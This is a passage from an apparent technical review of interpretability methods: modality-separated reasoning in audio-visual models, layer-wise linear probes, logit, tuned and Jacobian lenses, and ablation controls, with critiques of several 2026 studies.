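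Explained variance is a poor guide because it gives the most weight to the largest fluctuations. If one coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and another a variance of 1, an autoencoder that drops the second still explains $1000/1001$, or 99.9%, of the variance, even if the dropped coordinate controls the gripper. Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's fragility to its output format. Each movement consists of seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin, and the mistakes build up as the robot continues. Most failed runs ended with the arm almost motionless.

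### Writing about sound and vision separately

Another approach is to make a model write out its reasoning about each modality separately. *Separate First, Fuse Later* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about videos with sound. Such models can let one modality distort the other, for example by reporting bleating because a sheep is visible. The method makes the model name the more useful modality, write one passage about the picture and one about the sound, and then combine them in a summary and an answer. The main model, Qwen3-Omni, has 30 billion parameters, more than most models in this field.

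To build the training set, the researchers tested whether the model could answer questions from an existing dataset using the sound alone, the picture alone or both. They kept about 14,000 questions that needed one particular modality or the combination, and discarded those the model could answer from any of these inputs. In information decomposition terms, this roughly keeps the unique and synergistic cases and removes the redundant ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for naming the right modality, following the format and answering correctly.

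Writing about the picture and the sound in separate passages doesn't by itself separate the computation, because the model can still attend to the sound while writing about the picture. Li and colleagues therefore added an attention mask that stops positions in the visual passage from attending to the audio input, and positions in the audio passage from attending to the video input or the visual passage.

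In tests without extra training, the format alone raised accuracy on whether sound and picture match from 66.4% to 74.9%, but lowered accuracy on questions about the picture that the sound might distort from 82.0% to 79.9%. Adding the mask raised the latter to 84.0%. Blocking the audio input therefore changed the model's answers, even though the visual passage was supposed to be about the picture only. This is good evidence that information had crossed between the modalities despite the separate text.

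The mask also leaves all other connections open, so the audio and video inputs can still mix before the model starts writing. If the question comes after the recordings, its positions can collect information from both recordings, and both passages can then attend to those positions. The passages can also attend to the model's choice of the more useful modality, which depends on both inputs. The end-of-image token in Chameleon shows how much information a single position can relay.

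With training, format and mask together, Qwen3-Omni's average score on a benchmark for cross-modal hallucinations rose from 73.1% to 81.3%. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 75.8%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni improved much less, from 63.3% to 64.8%, and its accuracy on matching sound with picture fell by two points.

These scores show that the method can improve answers, but answers could improve even if the passages aren't independent. To test independence, one could replace the soundtrack with an unrelated one, keep the model's choice of modality fixed, and turn off random sampling. If the visual passage depended only on the picture and the question, it would stay the same word for word.

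## What layer-by-layer probes and lenses can show

Most models have no built-in boundary between streams, so researchers often check each layer for one. They train a probe on the hidden states at each layer and plot its accuracy, or they translate each hidden state into words with a tool called a lens. The resulting layer profile is easy to produce but also easy to overinterpret. For example, a probe that perfectly separates several kinds of reasoning at layer 32 does not by itself show that the model has a stream for each.

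### A perfect score and its cause

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested this inference in Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers. They used 250 questions for each of three kinds of reasoning:

- deduction, which derives what must follow from the premises (from the LogiQA 2.0 dataset)
- induction, which generalises from examples (from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions)
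- abduction, which picks the best explanation for some observations (from αNLI)

In the first stage, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the kind of reasoning from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. All the prompts end with the same words, so the last token's hidden state should be identical across prompts before the first layer, and no probe could beat chance there. Part of the rise therefore reflects attention gradually bringing information about the rest of the prompt to the last position.

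The second stage controlled for format. Each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" labeled the same examples, and a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The researchers then used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. When they subtracted this prediction and trained the probe on the remainder, its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

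But accuracy would have fallen whatever caused the original gap between deductive and inductive prompts. Suppose the deductive prompts have values 5, 6 and 7 along one direction, and the inductive ones have 1, 2 and 3. A regression given the dataset label predicts roughly the average for each group, 6 and 2. Subtracting these predictions leaves roughly −1, 0 and 1 for both groups, so the gap disappears even if it came entirely from a real difference in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without the dataset label.

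One of the paper's checks also looks wrong. A classifier that knew only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is chance, but the paper presents this as evidence that the number of options partly separates the groups. The classifier should have scored 66.7%, because only the abductive questions have two options. It could identify all 250 of those and get half of the other 500 right by always guessing the same one of the two remaining kinds. The recorded option counts may contain an error.

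In the third, behavioural stage, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with a short description of each kind of reasoning, using the cosine similarity between hidden states. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as a largely uniform strategy. With 750 answers, however, the standard deviation under chance would be only 1.7 points, so the result is about five standard deviations above the 33.3% expected by chance. The written reasoning does differ between the datasets, and this crude comparison may miss most of the difference.

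The last stage was a causal test. At layer 32, the researchers added the direction from one kind's average hidden state to another's while the model retried questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286.$$

The test used at most 15 questions, so the 8-point difference amounts to about one answer. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take several hundred questions. A corrected answer also doesn't mean that the model used a different kind of reasoning, because any disturbance that makes it switch between two or four options will sometimes produce the right answer.

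The study therefore demonstrates that perfect accuracy means little when the label coincides with the dataset. The prompt probe in π0.5 has a similar weakness, because it could have recognised a prohibition from the words "do not". The Qwen3-14B study doesn't show that the model lacks separate computations for the three kinds of reasoning.

### Different steps in the same solution

Comparing steps within the same solutions avoids this confound, because each solution contains several kinds of step. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset for problems in mathematics and related subjects. GPT-5 divided the solutions into steps and labelled each step with one of eight operations, such as recalling a rule, breaking a problem into parts or calculating. People also labelled 84 of the steps, and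 GPT-5's label matched the majority's on 64 of them.

The researchers then found a direction in the hidden states for each operation and tested it on held-out steps. When the hidden states came from the middle token of a step, the operations were most separable in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. The study controls for wording and position. The table gives the average AUC over the operations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

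| What the classifier receives | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words of the step | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Hidden states averaged over the step | 0.937 | 0.899 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states scored only 0.041 higher than the words. The Qwen3-8B directions also worked on steps from similar positions in the solution (0.916 to 0.973) and on steps with vocabulary typical of a different operation (0.919).

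These controls rule out simple cues, but the word classifier receives only the words of the step, while the hidden states also contain information from everything before it. For example, if the previous sentence is "We need the area of the circle", the next step is likely to recall a formula. A fairer baseline would also receive the preceding text, since the hidden states may do better only because they include that context.

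Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of each step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and that token's alignment with the correct operation's direction fell by 0.44 on average in a matched test. The same intervention didn't reduce alignment for five types of passage in a Harry Potter novel, but the probe for those passages had an average AUC of only 0.551, so there was little signal to lose. The experiment shows that the operation signal depends on earlier text, but it didn't test whether the model needs that signal to solve the problem.

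Steps with factual errors were almost as easy to classify as other steps from the same incorrect solutions (0.955 compared with 0.971). The directions therefore seem to reflect the kind of step in the text more than whether the model carries it out correctly. This is evidence that the model represents the operations, but showing that it has separate reasoning streams would require evidence that different components carry them out.

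### Turning hidden states into words

A probe needs labels in advance, whereas a lens can suggest what to look for. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Leaving out normalisation, it computes

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell,$$

where the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

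The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same format. In a hidden state with two dimensions, for example, the output layer might read "cat" from the first and "dog" from the second. If layer 10 stores evidence for a cat as $(0, 2)$ and later layers move it to $(2, 0)$, the logit lens gives "dog" at layer 10.

The tuned lens corrects for such changes by learning a translation for each layer:

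$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U (W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. In the example, the lens would learn to swap the two coordinates. But it may also learn to output results that the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and layer 10 represents only "spider". A lens trained on final predictions can learn to turn "spider" into "8", even if the model retrieves the number much later. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the logit lens does.

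Both lenses are harder to use on images than on text. No token stands for the exact shade of a wall or the curve of a handle, but a lens ranks all the tokens anyway and always returns a top word. The tuned lens has another problem at the image positions of adapter models. It learns to match the model's final prediction at the same position, but developers normally train these models to predict only text, so training usually doesn't correct the predictions at image positions. Native multimodal models that generate images do have tokens for pieces of a picture, but a person can't read those as words.

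Even at the position where the model answers, the top words can hide visual detail. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models generated scenes and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained linear probes to predict the object's properties from several kinds of information about the first answer token. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

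| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" in every layer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The same number of final scores, for the top tokens | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Hidden state from the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The final scores of several dozen tokens together contain as much information about colour as the best hidden state, but the scores for "yes" and "no" contain almost none. Someone who looks only at the top few words would miss this information.

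The third row matters for layer profiles because the tuned-lens curves for "yes" and "no" vary with the object's colour, shape and size. Two sets of prompts can therefore produce different curves just because their pictures differ, so such a difference is weak evidence of separate streams. The best hidden state also predicted the number of other objects in the scene with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. The question wasn't about those objects, so a probe can evidently find information the model has no obvious need for.

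### A shared space for many tasks

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's outputs. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

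The average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. A word ranks highly if, across many contexts, the hidden state would make the model more likely to produce it now or later. Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the paper calls the set of combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

Many of the experiments in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, whereas the field mostly relies on small open models. One test used four questions, about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in the same way each time, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

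Anthropic infers that all four computations read one shared representation. Each question was run separately, so the result more directly shows that the model stores the country in the same format regardless of which fact is requested. This shared format makes it harder to distinguish streams using only the hidden state. The capital and currency questions could use different components later, but a probe for "France" would give the same reading for both. Separating them requires finding the components that read the "France" direction and ablating them.

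In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, and its example of a famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language therefore reached the output by at least two routes, only one of which depended on the J-space. Anthropic reports that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity, so this lens doesn't capture most of the computation.

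The lens also covers only single-token concepts, which again excludes much visual content. In one example, it identifies a face in an image, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the same directions for images and text. A better test would apply the swap that changes "France" to "China" in text while the model processes an image of a French flag.

### What a layer profile leaves out

A computation can take several layers. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence. A probe for "seven" would peak later than a probe for "nine", and neither peak would show where the calculation happens. The same layers were handling the copying, so a peak doesn't identify a region used for only one task.

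Ablating one layer at a time can miss a layer's contribution for a different reason, which is that later layers may compensate. Suppose layer 10 adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and layer 20 adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 1. In the intact model, layer 20 adds nothing. If you ablate layer 10, layer 20 adds 1 and the score stays the same. Ablating layer 20 also changes nothing, so the profile is flat even though the model relies on layer 10. Barez and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, removing information from a hidden state can leave the answers unchanged.

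Salazar and colleagues found that blocking the direct connection from the image to the answer didn't reduce object-recognition accuracy, which may be a real example of this. Repeating the block with the activations on the route through the text frozen at their original values would help show whether that route took over or was active all along. In the toy model, ablating layer 10 with layer 20 frozen lowers the score from 1 to 0.

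Changes to early layers also affect everything computed after them. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) multiplied the outputs of 15 neurons associated with arithmetic in layer 8 of GPT-2 by 2.5, and poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. They attribute the asymmetry to layer order, since layer 8 feeds into layer 21 but not the reverse.

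This is weak evidence about the particular neurons. Akhtar and colleagues report no comparison with 15 random neurons from layer 8, and elsewhere they write that the layer-8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry. Layer order also can't fully explain the second result, because a change in layer 21 can still reach the output of an arithmetic prompt. But the general point follows from the architecture, and it means that the bars in an ablation profile don't show each layer's share of the total effect. Suppose two layers each add 1 to a score, and the first also makes the second add another 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Ablating either layer lowers the score by 1.5, so the two losses add up to 3, which is more than the total.

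Averages can hide differences in timing as well. Jeong and colleagues checked where in the text an operation's signal first became strong, in the first five layers and in the five layers where the probe worked best. For all eight operations, the signal in the best layers appeared earlier on average. For translating words into formulas, it appeared 3.8 tokens earlier on average, but it came first in only 39% of the examples, and the median difference was zero. For calculation, it came first in 77%. (Jeong and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because signals in early layers are more like short spikes, which the method may detect less reliably.)

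The same thing happens when a profile combines tasks. If a probe works in layers 5 to 15 for half of the prompts and in layers 15 to 25 for the other half, the average curve peaks at layer 15, which is at the edge of both ranges. The peak's position also depends on how researchers summarise a step. In Jeong and colleagues' study, averaging the hidden states over all the step's tokens often made the operations separable in earlier layers than using one token did.

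### Controls for a claim about layers

The first control is to balance the dataset. A researcher studying deduction and abduction could write both kinds of question about the same passages, with similar wording and the same number of options. The probe should then work on formats and subjects that were not in its training data. Text classifiers given the same context as the model can show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the wording alone.

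Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that much of its success comes from its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. Researchers should report the layer-by-layer curve separately for each task and type of token, with results from several random seeds and data splits. If they make a claim about the best layer, they should choose that layer using different prompts from those used to report its score.

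A claim that the model uses the property requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the probe's direction $w$ from the hidden state,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and measure the effect on the model's answers. They can compare this with removing random directions that change the hidden state by the same amount. If the answers don't change, a newly trained probe can check whether the property is still recoverable from other directions, and freezing the later layers can reveal compensation.

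To show that two tasks use separate streams, a researcher should test the removal of each task's direction. Removing the direction for task A should damage A much more than B, and removing the direction for B should do the reverse. Both tasks need to be difficult enough for the model to lose accuracy. At image positions, where a lens may return a word that doesn't fit, the researcher should also change the direction for that word and check that the model's answer about the picture changes accordingly.
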